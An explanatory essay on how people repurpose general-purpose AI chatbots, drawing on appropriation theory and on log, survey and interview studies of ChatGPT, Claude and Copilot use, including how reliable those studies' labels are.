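# How people repurpose general-purpose AI tools, and how their goals change with long use

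## What does it mean to repurpose a general-purpose AI tool?

A general-purpose AI tool is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that a company offers for an open-ended range of tasks. Users can type a tax question, a broken spreadsheet formula or a draft wedding speech into the same text box, and they decide what the tool is for. Researchers call it appropriation when users adapt a technology to their own purposes, including ones its designers did not foresee. Much of the theory dates from the 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers were studying meeting software, email filters and document systems. Chatbots are a harder case for this theory, and they also raise the question of whether long use changes what people want as well as what they do.

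An invented example shows the difficulty. The owner of a small bakery signs up for ChatGPT in January to translate emails from an Italian flour supplier. By March she pastes in her own replies and asks for a firmer tone. In May the supplier misses a delivery, and she asks whether to drop him. By autumn she opens the chat most evenings to write about her brother, who owns half the bakery and wants to sell. She has used the same product with the same settings throughout. Real users also switch between purposes. *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the chat histories of 36 undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024, before AI agents were common, and found that students treated ChatGPT as a workhorse at one moment and an emotional companion at another.

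### Request, task and goal

We can separate the bakery owner's request (the words she types) from her task (the work those words should get done) and her goal (the purpose of that work). In January, her request was for a translation, her task was to understand an email, and her goal was to keep the bakery supplied with flour. In March, the request and the task were both new, but the goal was the same. If she had just learned to write longer and more exact instructions for her translations, only her requests would have changed.

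Conversely, the same request can serve different tasks and goals. "Make this shorter" can apply to a supplier email or to a letter offering to buy out her brother.

The evening conversations are harder to interpret. Months of use may have left her wanting something she did not want before, such as company at the end of the day or a way out of the business. Or she may have worried about her brother for years and only now found somewhere to talk about it. The transcripts could look the same either way. This matters because much of the evidence on how people use chatbots comes from log studies, which classify records of real conversations, usually with a language model. Researchers can infer the task from the requests in a log with fair confidence, but they often have to guess the goal.

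### Four senses of intended use

It is easy to tell when someone has repurposed a single-purpose machine. A dishwasher is made to wash dishes, so a person who cooks salmon in one has repurposed it. A chatbot has no fixed function, so a use of it has to be compared with something the developer did or thought. There are at least four candidates: what the developer designed the chatbot to do, what the developer advertised, what the developer permits, and what the developer foresaw.

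For older software, we can often identify repurposing by comparing how people use a program with what it was designed to do. In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, Orlikowski (2000), who studies technology in organisations at MIT, gives the example of tax-preparation programs. Their makers built in the tax code, the arithmetic and the layout of the official forms, but people may use such a program to print blank forms and fill them in by hand, or to learn the tax code. These uses clearly depart from the design. For a chatbot, this comparison is much less helpful because developers train one model to respond to instructions on almost any subject, whether the user wants to translate an email or talk about a brother.

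Advertisements for a tool describe fewer uses than it was designed for, and they help create the uses they describe. Orlikowski notes that people's understanding of a technology depends heavily on what vendors, journalists, consultants and trainers tell them, and that users often believe persuasive claims without concrete evidence. Permitted uses are a separate category, because a developer's terms of use can forbid something the model does very well and allow many uses that no advertisement mentions.

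Foresight is the weakest sense, because a developer can expect a use without intending it. For example, a developer may foresee that some people will ask for malicious code and forbid it for that reason. Developers are also bad at predicting uses. *Technologies-in-Practice* (Orlikowski, 1999), an earlier version of the same argument, describes how people in the 1950s designated the fax machine for broadcasting, but later users used it to send documents from one point to another. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in 1989 so that European high-energy physicists could share research, and did not anticipate what others would do with it.

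These senses often apply to different uses, so the everyday words need some care. "Misuse" describes use outside what the developer permits. "Unplanned use" describes use that the developer did not design for, advertise or foresee, and most of it may be harmless. "Ordinary use" describes what many people do, whatever anyone intended. The bakery owner's evening conversations are probably permitted, may or may not appear in any advertisement, and are ordinary only if many other people have them. The label can also change while the use stays the same, because a use that surprises a developer one year is foreseen the next.

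### Theories of appropriation before chatbots

In *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole (1994) proposed adaptive structuration theory to explain why new information systems often failed to bring the changes organisations hoped for, or brought them in some places and not others. They argued that a system's effects depend on both the structures it offers, meaning rules and resources for action, and the structures that emerge as people work with it. Their main example was the group decision support system, software that helps a small group in a meeting list ideas, weigh options and vote.

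The theory separates a technology's spirit from its features. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008), which looks back over twenty years of the work, describes the spirit as the general intent and values behind a system, and the features as its specific functions, such as voting or the anonymous entry of ideas. The spirit of the researchers' own system, SAMM, was participatory and democratic decision-making guided by rational discussion. Designers usually choose features to promote the spirit, but people can use them in ways that conflict with it. For example, a group that sees the software as a way to save time might take a vote and rush on to the next item, using a feature intended for careful joint decisions to cut discussion short.

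Appropriation is faithful when people use a tool in line with its spirit, and unfaithful or, in the later paper, ironic when their use goes against it. Calling a group's use unfaithful or ironic means only that it diverged from the designers' intent, not that the group did anything wrong. The Minnesota team could measure this divergence because it had written the spirit down beforehand. The researchers videotaped meetings in which members were free to use or ignore the software, then scored whether people used each feature in a way consistent with the stated values. They also asked novices to describe SAMM, and the answers matched the intended spirit fairly well. *Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration* instead uses a scale for how faithfully users believe they have appropriated a system. These self-reports are easier to collect, but users can misjudge how faithful they were.

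Orlikowski objected to this starting point, arguing that a program has no social structures inside it for users to appropriate. A voting function is a piece of code, and it becomes a rule for a group only when the group routinely votes with it. She focuses instead on the "technology-in-practice", her term for the pattern of rules and resources that people produce through repeated use. Two offices with the same software can therefore have different technologies-in-practice. She also suggests that most people use at best a quarter of what their word processors and spreadsheets can do. She replaces the word "appropriation" with "enactment" because her analysis begins with what people do with a technology rather than what designers put into it.

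The two positions are closer than they sound. DeSanctis and colleagues write that, for practical purposes, a voting feature does not exist for a group that never considers it. The positions differ mainly in that judging faithfulness requires an intent to compare use against, while Orlikowski's approach can do without one.

In Orlikowski's account, repeated use also tends to become habitual. In her study with Marcie Tyre of process technologies in companies, patterns of use formed quickly and then resisted change, even though the technologies kept causing operational problems. People do break these patterns, Orlikowski writes, when their awareness, knowledge, power, motivations or circumstances change, or when the technology does. She treats motivation here as a cause of new uses. The claim that using a tool can also change a person's goals is separate and needs its own evidence.

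Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, uses "appropriation" more loosely than adaptive structuration theory does, and says explicitly that he means something different. In *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, Dourish (2003) defines it as the process through which people adopt technologies, adapt them and work them into what they already do. Changing the settings counts, and so does using an unmodified tool for a new purpose. Even saving files is an example, since people invent folders and naming schemes to make a rigid hierarchy fit their own work. This definition suits chatbots better because it has no test of faithfulness and because appropriation, in this sense, continues for as long as the use does. It also gives designers a reason to leave room for unexpected uses, an idea that Dix (2007) turned into guidelines in *Designing for Appropriation*.

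In *Users and Customizable Software*, Mackay (1990) argued that people adjust to a technology and also adjust it to suit themselves, with each process influencing the other over time. Mackay called this relation co-adaptive. Mackay spent two years following users of an email-sorting program, then interviewed 51 staff members at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, and collected their customisation files. People customised most when they first joined, when they knew least about the software and what they would eventually do with it. Most made fewer and fewer changes after that, whatever their technical skill. Those who did customise tried to preserve their setup when the software changed, either by making the new version behave like the old one or by refusing to use the new version. The proportions may differ elsewhere, since this was an unusually technical workplace, but the finding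 is a reason not to assume that longer use means more experimentation.

In the early 1990s, the human-computer interaction researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described a longer loop, which they called the task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool for people's existing tasks, the tool makes new tasks possible or worthwhile, and people then need another tool for those. For example, word processors made revision easy, so people circulated more drafts and then needed software to track everyone's changes. The tool changes the work people set themselves, which is closer to a change of goals than anything in the theories of faithful use. But it still isn't a change of goals, because a writer who circulates six drafts instead of two may still want the same thing, a good document.

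### What carries over to chatbots

The point about features that nobody considers applies even more strongly to chatbots. SAMM had menus, so a group could at least read what it offered, whereas a chatbot mostly presents an empty box. Users learn what it does by trying it, hearing from other people or reading about it, so two people with the same subscription may in effect have different tools. DeSanctis and colleagues observe that a restrictive system tends to produce faithful but inflexible use, while a looser one leaves more room for both improvisation and ironic use. This trade-off between control and freedom also applies to general-purpose chatbots, which are about as loose as software gets.

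The idea of spirit applies less well to general-purpose AI tools. If a product is intended to help with whatever the user brings, very few uses count as unfaithful to that intent, so a use has to be compared with what the developer permits instead.

Mackay's distinction between normal use and customisation is also less clear for chatbots. In Mackay's spreadsheet example, setting a column to ten characters each time is normal use, and changing the default width is customisation. The chatbot equivalents would be asking for short answers in every conversation and saving that preference once. But many assistants now also have a memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones and can change how the assistant responds even if the user did not choose to save anything. Mackay's customisations, by contrast, were stored in files that users could open, copy and share.

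Developers also replace the underlying model, often under the same product name. Orlikowski wrote that technologies are never "complete", only stable for the time being. Users can often notice the changes she gives as examples, such as plug-ins they install and faults somebody repairs, but a new model can alter the answer to every request at once. If the bakery owner's messages get shorter over six months, she may have formed a habit, the newer model may need less explanation, or the tool's memory may be supplying what she used to type. The task-artifact cycle also speeds up. Designers used to have to notice a new task and build something for it. With a chatbot, users often need only type a new sentence, and the developer may learn of the task afterwards from the logs, if at all.

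### Three claims about change

People who say that AI use "is changing" may have any of three claims in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

A population's uses change when the mix of tasks across all users differs from last year's. Counting tasks is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show whether any individual has changed. Suppose 100 early users each send ten messages a week, six of them about programming. Then 300 newcomers arrive who each send ten a week, one of them about programming. The programming share falls from 60% to 22.5%, though no one's habits have changed. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from who is being counted. Early users were already a mixed group. In *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026) surveyed 344 ChatGPT users in April 2023 and sorted them into four types with different priorities, from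 "AI Enthusiasts" to "Reserved Explorers". If types like these join or leave at different rates, the totals can shift while everyone's habits stay the same. A single survey cannot show whether people move from one type to another.

Another claim is that individuals change their habits, making different requests or bringing different tasks after months of use. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people and compare their use by tenure, the time since they signed up. They also have to separate changes in the person from the effects of a new model or memory feature released during those months.

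The strongest claim is that an individual's preferences shift, meaning that what they want changes, and not only how they ask for it. Researchers can rarely establish a preference shift from logs alone, because a new task may serve an old goal, and because someone may have long had a goal that looks new but lacked an easy enough way to pursue it. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before and after using the tool, and ideally compare them with similar people who used it differently or not at all. For the bakery owner, they would need to know whether she already wanted to keep the business, or to leave it, before she first wrote to ChatGPT about her brother.

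## What do people use these tools for, and how is that known?

People mostly use chatbots for ordinary tasks, such as rewriting an email, looking up a fact or planning a week of meals. The largest studies come from the companies that run the chatbots, because they have the chat records. They can sample a million or more conversations, but each has data only on its own users, and outsiders can rarely check the results. Independent researchers depend on volunteers who donate their chat histories or answer questions, and the resulting figures often differ from the companies'.

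### How a log study works

Two studies describe in some detail what would happen if one of the bakery owner's evening conversations about her brother ended up in a company's sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and its application to a million of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenAI's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

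The researchers first draw a random sample from the accounts they chose to include. Both teams left out business customers, so the bakery owner could appear if she has a personal account, but an employee on a company subscription could not. The results also depend on the dates sampled. In a 2026 report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Its earlier reports relied on seven-day samples, so a badly chosen week could have made tax conversations seem more common than they usually are. The company now samples some conversations every day.

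Software then strips out personal details. In the ChatGPT study, this happened before a model labelled the messages, and no human read them, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. In Clio, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation and is instructed to omit anything private. The summary of the bakery owner's conversation might read "get advice on a family disagreement over a shared business". Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 conversations. It flagged private information in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions that analysts see.

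Chatterji and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5, to assign each message to one of 24 fixed topics, which they combined into six larger categories. They labelled single messages because some people switch subjects within one endless conversation. But a message such as "should I tell him before Christmas?" means little alone, so they also gave the model up to ten earlier messages.

Clio derives its categories from the data instead of using a fixed list. It converts each summary into an embedding, a long string of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, a procedure that assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. A language model writes a title for each group and sorts the thousands of small groups into a few dozen broad ones. This approach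 suits a search for unplanned uses, because researchers don't have to think of a use beforehand to find it. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, found a group of conversations in which people had Claude run their tabletop role-playing games. A fixed list is better for measuring trends, since its categories stay the same from month to month.

Small labelling rules can change the totals. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), the model is instructed to assign a conversation that covers several subjects to the one with the most evidence, and to label a bare "hello" as unclear. If the bakery owner talks first about flour prices and then about her brother, only one of those subjects is counted.

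### How good are the labels?

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, while random guessing would get 5% right. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the team also checked Clio's summaries of 100 real conversations chosen at random, and 93% were accurate. The errors mostly came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the requests. The people hardest to describe are therefore those who use a chatbot for many purposes at once, who are also the most interesting for a study of repurposing.

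The ChatGPT team could not read its own users' messages, so it compared the model's labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. There were only 149 of these, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical commentary, and the human labellers often disagreed with one another. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

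p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human labellers had a kappa of 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft, ran into the same problem with "task completion", or whether the chatbot finished what the user wanted done. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on 62% of them, but their kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49%. The model that labelled the full dataset reached a kappa of 0.29 with one person and 0.12 with the other. After adjusting for how common each label was, the researchers estimated that the two people would accept the model's label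 in 72% and 81% of conversations. They also found that many "incomplete" conversations had no clear task to complete, for example because the user had typed only "Hi". They treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete a request was.

If two people can't agree on whether a conversation succeeded, the model has no settled answer to reproduce. Labelling ten times as many conversations would only give a more precise estimate of something vague. Labels for subject matter are more reliable. In earlier tests of the prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson adapted, GPT-4 matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.70 for subject and 0.57 for the user's intent. We can therefore put more weight on a finding that people ask about health than on a finding that the answers satisfied them.

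### What happens when companies publish only totals?

The last step is to publish totals and discard the rest. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. When the ChatGPT team linked messages to users' occupations, it used a "data clean room", a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. These rules protect the bakery owner, but not perfectly, because *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from reports like Clio's.

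The rules also hide rare uses. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot establish that a behaviour is absent, what users intended, or what they did after closing the chat. Outsiders also can't see what is in a category such as "practical guidance". *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as the OpenAI study, gives this as a reason for collecting 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

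### What the logs contain

Log studies now cover several products and groups of users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for a year. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that companies buy with their office software. Anthropic's 2026 report covers Claude's chat interface and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

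| Source | Tool and users | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT, consumer plans | July 2025 | Practical guidance 28.8%, seeking information 24.4%, writing 23.9% of messages |
| Rutgers University | ChatGPT, volunteer US panel | July 2025 to June 2026 | Health 10.2% of conversations, the largest of 28 subjects |
| Anthropic | Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | By output: explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% of conversations |
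| *AI in the Enterprise* | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Published 2026 | Work 82–89%, personal use about 10% |

In the ChatGPT study, "practical guidance" means advice that the chatbot can tailor to the person, including tutoring, how-to questions, fitness plans and brainstorming. "Seeking information" means looking up facts, products or recipes, which co-author David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) was "basically the same thing as Google search". Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of messages in the year to July 2025, while writing fell from 34% to 24% and technical help from nearly 12% to 5%. In more than half of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they supplied. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

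Work's share of ChatGPT messages fell. In June 2024, 53% of messages were unrelated to work, and by mid-2025, 73% were. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over the year, but other messages grew eightfold, with more than two thirds of that growth inside existing cohorts of users. The trend seems to have continued in early 2026, when the balance between work and other uses on consumer accounts was in line with past trends, according to OpenAI's *2026Q1 update*.

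Claude's users are more technical. *Clio* found in 2024 that web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. A comparison in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put computing and mathematical tasks at 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. In Anthropic's spring 2026 figures, only about a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work. Both figures can be right, because a conversation that explains a bug is a computing task, but its output is an explanation.

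Anthropic also found that personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes peak around 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m.

Users decide what to do with a general-purpose chatbot, but the setting in which a company offers it probably explains much of the difference in use between products. Microsoft 365 Copilot appears beside people's documents and work email, and they use it for work. Hicke and Tomlinson report that in spring 2024, before agents were common, 62% of conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, were simple factual lookups. In both cases, the underlying models could do far more.

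### Messages, people and importance

Estimates of how much people use these tools for health depend on what researchers count. In the Rutgers University panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. When the researchers used a classifier that read every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share of conversations rose to 22%. In the ChatGPT study, health has no large category of its own, and much of it falls under practical guidance.

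Counting messages gives more weight to long conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about tutoring averaged 3.13 turns and conversations about translation 1.35. If people started equal numbers of each, tutoring would account for 70% of the turns. Conversation length also varies by product. The median Claude conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork, but the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contains one human prompt. Counting messages would make the same work look thirteen times as common in chat.

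These counts don't measure importance. The bakery owner might send 200 messages about supplier emails and six about whether to sell her business. Someone counting her messages would conclude that she uses ChatGPT for correspondence, but she might say she kept paying for it because of the six about selling.

The most public disagreement about chatbot use stems partly from differences in the data. A 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, while Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. The ranking came from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are much more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that fixed a spreadsheet formula. Forum posts are therefore poor evidence of how common a use is, though they may be reasonable evidence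 of which uses people find remarkable.

The 1.9% share in the logs still represents many messages. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion a week by July 2025, so it comes to roughly 340 million. The share also misses some personal conversations that fall under other labels, since a request to reword a text to an ex-husband could count as writing. Other datasets give higher shares. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses participants' own ChatGPT logs and finds that mental health accounts for 5.7% of conversations. In the Rutgers panel, emotional support makes up 20% of the broader health group, or about 4% of all conversations. The populations and definitions differ, so these numbers don't establish a trend. In all three datasets, such conversations are a minority of use, well behind everyday questions and writing.

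### Surveys against logs

People forget what they type, so surveys can give a different picture of use than chat logs do. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 people who answered a survey with 24 who donated their ChatGPT histories. The two groups were fairly similar in how long and how often they used the tool in a typical day, but they differed sharply in prompt length. The share of paragraph-length prompts was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey, and the share of one-line prompts was about 42 points higher in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey, and programming and translation showed some of the largest gaps.

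A likely explanation is that people remember the prompts they put effort into and forget short follow-ups such as "shorter please" and "now in Dutch". But Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own logs, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups, which were small and mostly young and male. Older research on phones and social media also found that people tend to overlook brief interactions. The shorter list of tasks matters more for the study of repurposing, because people can easily leave a use they tried on a whim off a questionnaire.

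Researchers can also link surveys and logs for the same people, as Anthropic did with about 9,700 Claude users in 2026. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. The managers were mostly using Claude for other things, which a survey of job titles alone would not have shown. People with computing or mathematical jobs were overrepresented, at about 30% of respondents against 4% of US employees.

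Summaries of published studies can also introduce errors. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the OpenAI study, presents 28.8% and 24.4% as shares of non-work use, but they are shares of all messages. Companies also choose what to publish. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 public documents from major AI developers, from marketing pages to technical reports. The documents described potential uses more often than actual ones, rarely covered where or when people used the tools, and often left the methods unclear. Many made general statements that their data could not support, and their claims about what people use AI for may be advertising.

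Balayn and colleagues suggest separating what a report asks about use, how its researchers found the answer, and whom they studied. The ChatGPT study is unusually clear on these points, but it covers only one company's consumer customers, and several of the study's authors work for that company.

### What is in WildChat?

Academics who cannot get company logs often use WildChat, which offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. It did this through pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The latest version holds millions of conversations from 2023 to 2025, and researchers have used it to study behaviour, train models and build tests for new ones. But most people don't go to Hugging Face for help with everyday tasks such as writing a cover letter, so WildChat's users may not be typical.

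Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, grouping users by how many days they were active. Even among the least active users, those with ten or fewer active days, the topics differed greatly between the two datasets. In this group, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Bing Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Travel was about five times as common in Bing Copilot.

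The researchers then measured the overall difference between the two datasets using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the subjects people raised, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's lightest users and 0.19 from its heaviest, who were active on 26 days or more. For the kinds of task, it was 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat as a whole therefore looks most like Copilot's heaviest users. Bing Copilot is not a neutral baseline, since people reach it through a search engine and the data came only from its English-language interface, and some of the gap must reflect that. But the comparison is enough to show that WildChat cannot stand in for chatbot users in general.

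Some people also seem to have used WildChat's free chat page as a free data-processing service. The number of conversations spikes hugely from September 2024, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced to large batches of prompts with identical wording around different pieces of text. The prompts asked the model to translate passages or pick out names. Software usually sends requests like these through an API, a paid connection that lets one program call another. Because of these batches, the researchers excluded everything after August 2024. They found that removing the remaining templated prompts made little difference to their trends.

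Trends can also mislead. Between March 2023 and September 2024, the share of WildChat conversations devoted to more complex information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. In Bing Copilot, it rose from 12.7% to 19.2% over the six months of 2024 studied. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* uses WildChat to suggest that people are broadening their use towards personal and reflective topics. This may well be right, since the larger ChatGPT study also found growth outside work, but WildChat is weak evidence for it. The human checks in the ChatGPT study have the same weakness, because labellers practised on conversations that ordinary ChatGPT users might never have.

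### What people say they want

Transcripts record only the conversation itself, so researchers have to ask people what they hoped to get from it. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude that asked a set list of questions and could follow up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted the answers by identifying one main wish for each person.

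An interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, so their answers describe hopes rather than use. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better or more meaningful work. Personal transformation, which includes emotional wellbeing and self-understanding, came next with 13.7%, followed by help managing daily life with 13.5% and more free time with 11.1%. Creative expression was the main wish of 5.6%. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their hope, 81% said yes. The most common example was productivity, at 32%, and 6.1% described emotional support.

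The follow-up questions are the most useful part of the interviews for distinguishing tasks from goals. Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some who wanted to automate their email said they wanted more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother. That goal might not be clear from a log, because a colleague who wanted a promotion could have sent identical requests.

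If an interviewer keeps asking what something is for, most people will eventually mention family, money, time or health, whether or not they had any of these in mind when they opened the chat. Anthropic's interview also asked about hopes before concerns, and everyone who answered already used Claude and had chosen to spend time talking to it. The percentages describe that group and should not be taken as a measure of what the public wants.

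Interviews can also reveal changes in people's goals that don't show up in logs. A former butcher in Chile, who had hardly touched a computer before, told the interviewer that money was the original motive for starting a business with AI, but that the motive now was seeing the product work and help people. The butcher was recalling this after the business had started to go well, though, and people often revise their reasons to fit how things turned out. Anthropic interviewed each person only once, so it has no answer from before the butcher first used AI to compare with this one.

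## How do unplanned uses arise, and how do developers respond?

Most unplanned uses probably begin with someone trying to finish a task they already had. Suppose the bakery owner thinks her emails to suppliers sound like a brochure, so she tells ChatGPT to write as a tired shopkeeper would. It works, and a few weeks later she tells it to act as a blunt business adviser. She now has a second use for the product without buying anything or changing a setting.

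### How users make a general tool fit

Ammari and colleagues followed this process closely in their study of students, although the chats end in January 2024, before agents were common. The students attended one research university in the north-eastern United States and received $10 each for exporting their full ChatGPT histories, which totalled 10,536 messages. Two researchers read 1,882 messages from 12 of the students to build a list of codes, which GPT-4o then applied to the rest.

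The researchers identified five "use genres" in more than 2,600 prompts. These are patterns of use that grow out of a person's practical situation instead of a designer's plan. In the most common genre, the academic workhorse, students gave short commands to get coursework done. Nearly a third of the requests to generate content were multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, often copied from course materials. Students also treated ChatGPT as an emotional companion ("Hey buddy, ready to help me suffer through stats again?") and as a partner for planning and checking their own learning. In the other two genres, students responded to bad answers by rewording the request and trying again (repair), or by questioning the answer and sometimes giving up on the chatbot (trust calibration).

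Students learned through use that detailed prompts got better answers, so they added assignment instructions and terms from the course. They also learned that code usually took several rounds of prompting. Some of their tactics were workarounds for the faults of a particular version. ChatGPT could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in long sessions it lost track of what students had told it earlier. It also cut off long programs halfway through a function, so students typed "continue" until they had the rest. Such workarounds are probably less necessary now that models can handle far more text.

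The genres are less distinct than their names suggest. In the paper, "That actually makes sense this time" is an example of both sharing a success with a companion and checking one's own understanding, and "This doesn't help" is an example of both repair and lost trust. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with human judgments, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.91, but only for the underlying codes. Two researchers worked out the genres together afterwards, so there is no measure of whether other people would find the same five. Thanks and celebration made up 12% of interactions, and some of that must be ordinary politeness.

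OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a general chatbot and did not announce an education version until May 2024, after the chats that Ammari and colleagues studied had ended. Using it for homework was therefore as much a repurposing as using it for companionship, although Ammari and colleagues describe the emotional uses as going far beyond ChatGPT's "designed educational functions".

Users can also save their adaptations for reuse. Many keep a prompt that worked and paste new material into it. The people who sent large batches of identically worded prompts through WildChat seem to have done this with software. Users can also write custom instructions, which the tool applies to every conversation. They can upload documents, so that the chatbot answers from the bakery's price list rather than from general knowledge, or connect it to a calendar or an email account.

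### Repurposing at work

An employee who finds a new use for a chatbot also has to fit it in with other people's plans. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. It distinguishes top-down automation, where managers pick a process for AI to take over, from bottom-up experimentation, where employees find uses themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, points out that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Anthropic was also interviewing its own customers, which makes the results "a signal rather than a census", as Neely (2026) puts it in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*.

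Many of the bottom-up experiments were small programs by people who had never written one. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes a former airport operations manager who built software to track vehicles and a quality inspector at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration rates. Some didn't know they were using Python until Claude told them. Most of the employees had found a new way to do an old task. Of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could categorise, 80% automated work that people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20% replaced existing software.

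In the clearest top-down example, a company introduced an AI tool to check documents against its approval rules. Managers hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. The tool could do the work, but managers struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice as many documents. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and management considered handing out gift cards to speed things up. Top-down projects also tend to need the people whose work they will replace to write the prompts and judge the results, and one employee told the interviewers that cooperating would amount to building their own coffin.

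Employees could start their own experiments much more easily, because the person who had the problem also built the solution and kept the benefit. But many of these experiments never spread beyond the person who started them. At one law firm, two partners called in an assistant to discuss his use of AI. He expected to lose his job, but the partners had noticed that his letters were better than his colleagues' and wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. He refused to share his method with anyone. An executive elsewhere found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend them walking their dogs.

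It was reasonable for employees to keep their AI shortcuts secret, since anyone who shares one can expect more work and perhaps a smaller team. Huxiu reports that among the uses for which interviewees described a benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly helped employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest.

People dropped other projects because of the upkeep they would need. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, then worked out that a commercial one cost $30 to $100 a month and that a homemade one would need someone to maintain it. An equipment maker used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the feature because it had no support staff who spoke those languages.

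The interviews suggest what helps experiments spread through a company, though they don't show what share do. Some companies set up shared data stores and secure places to host software, so people in sales or operations could query company data and build tools that colleagues could use too. Many of the uses that interviewees valued most also involved reorganising jobs. At one construction firm, project managers used to spend every morning phoning building sites for progress updates. An AI agent now collects the updates, and the managers talk to clients instead. At another company, executives began running their own database queries with AI, and the company decided it could do without junior analysts. Neely thinks this will hurt the company later because juniors learn their trade by writing and defending those queries.

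### From Claude Code to Cowork

Developers have roughly four ways to respond when users find a new use. They can build a product around it, tolerate it with a disclaimer, restrict it, or change how the model behaves. Anthropic's Cowork is a well-documented example of such a product.

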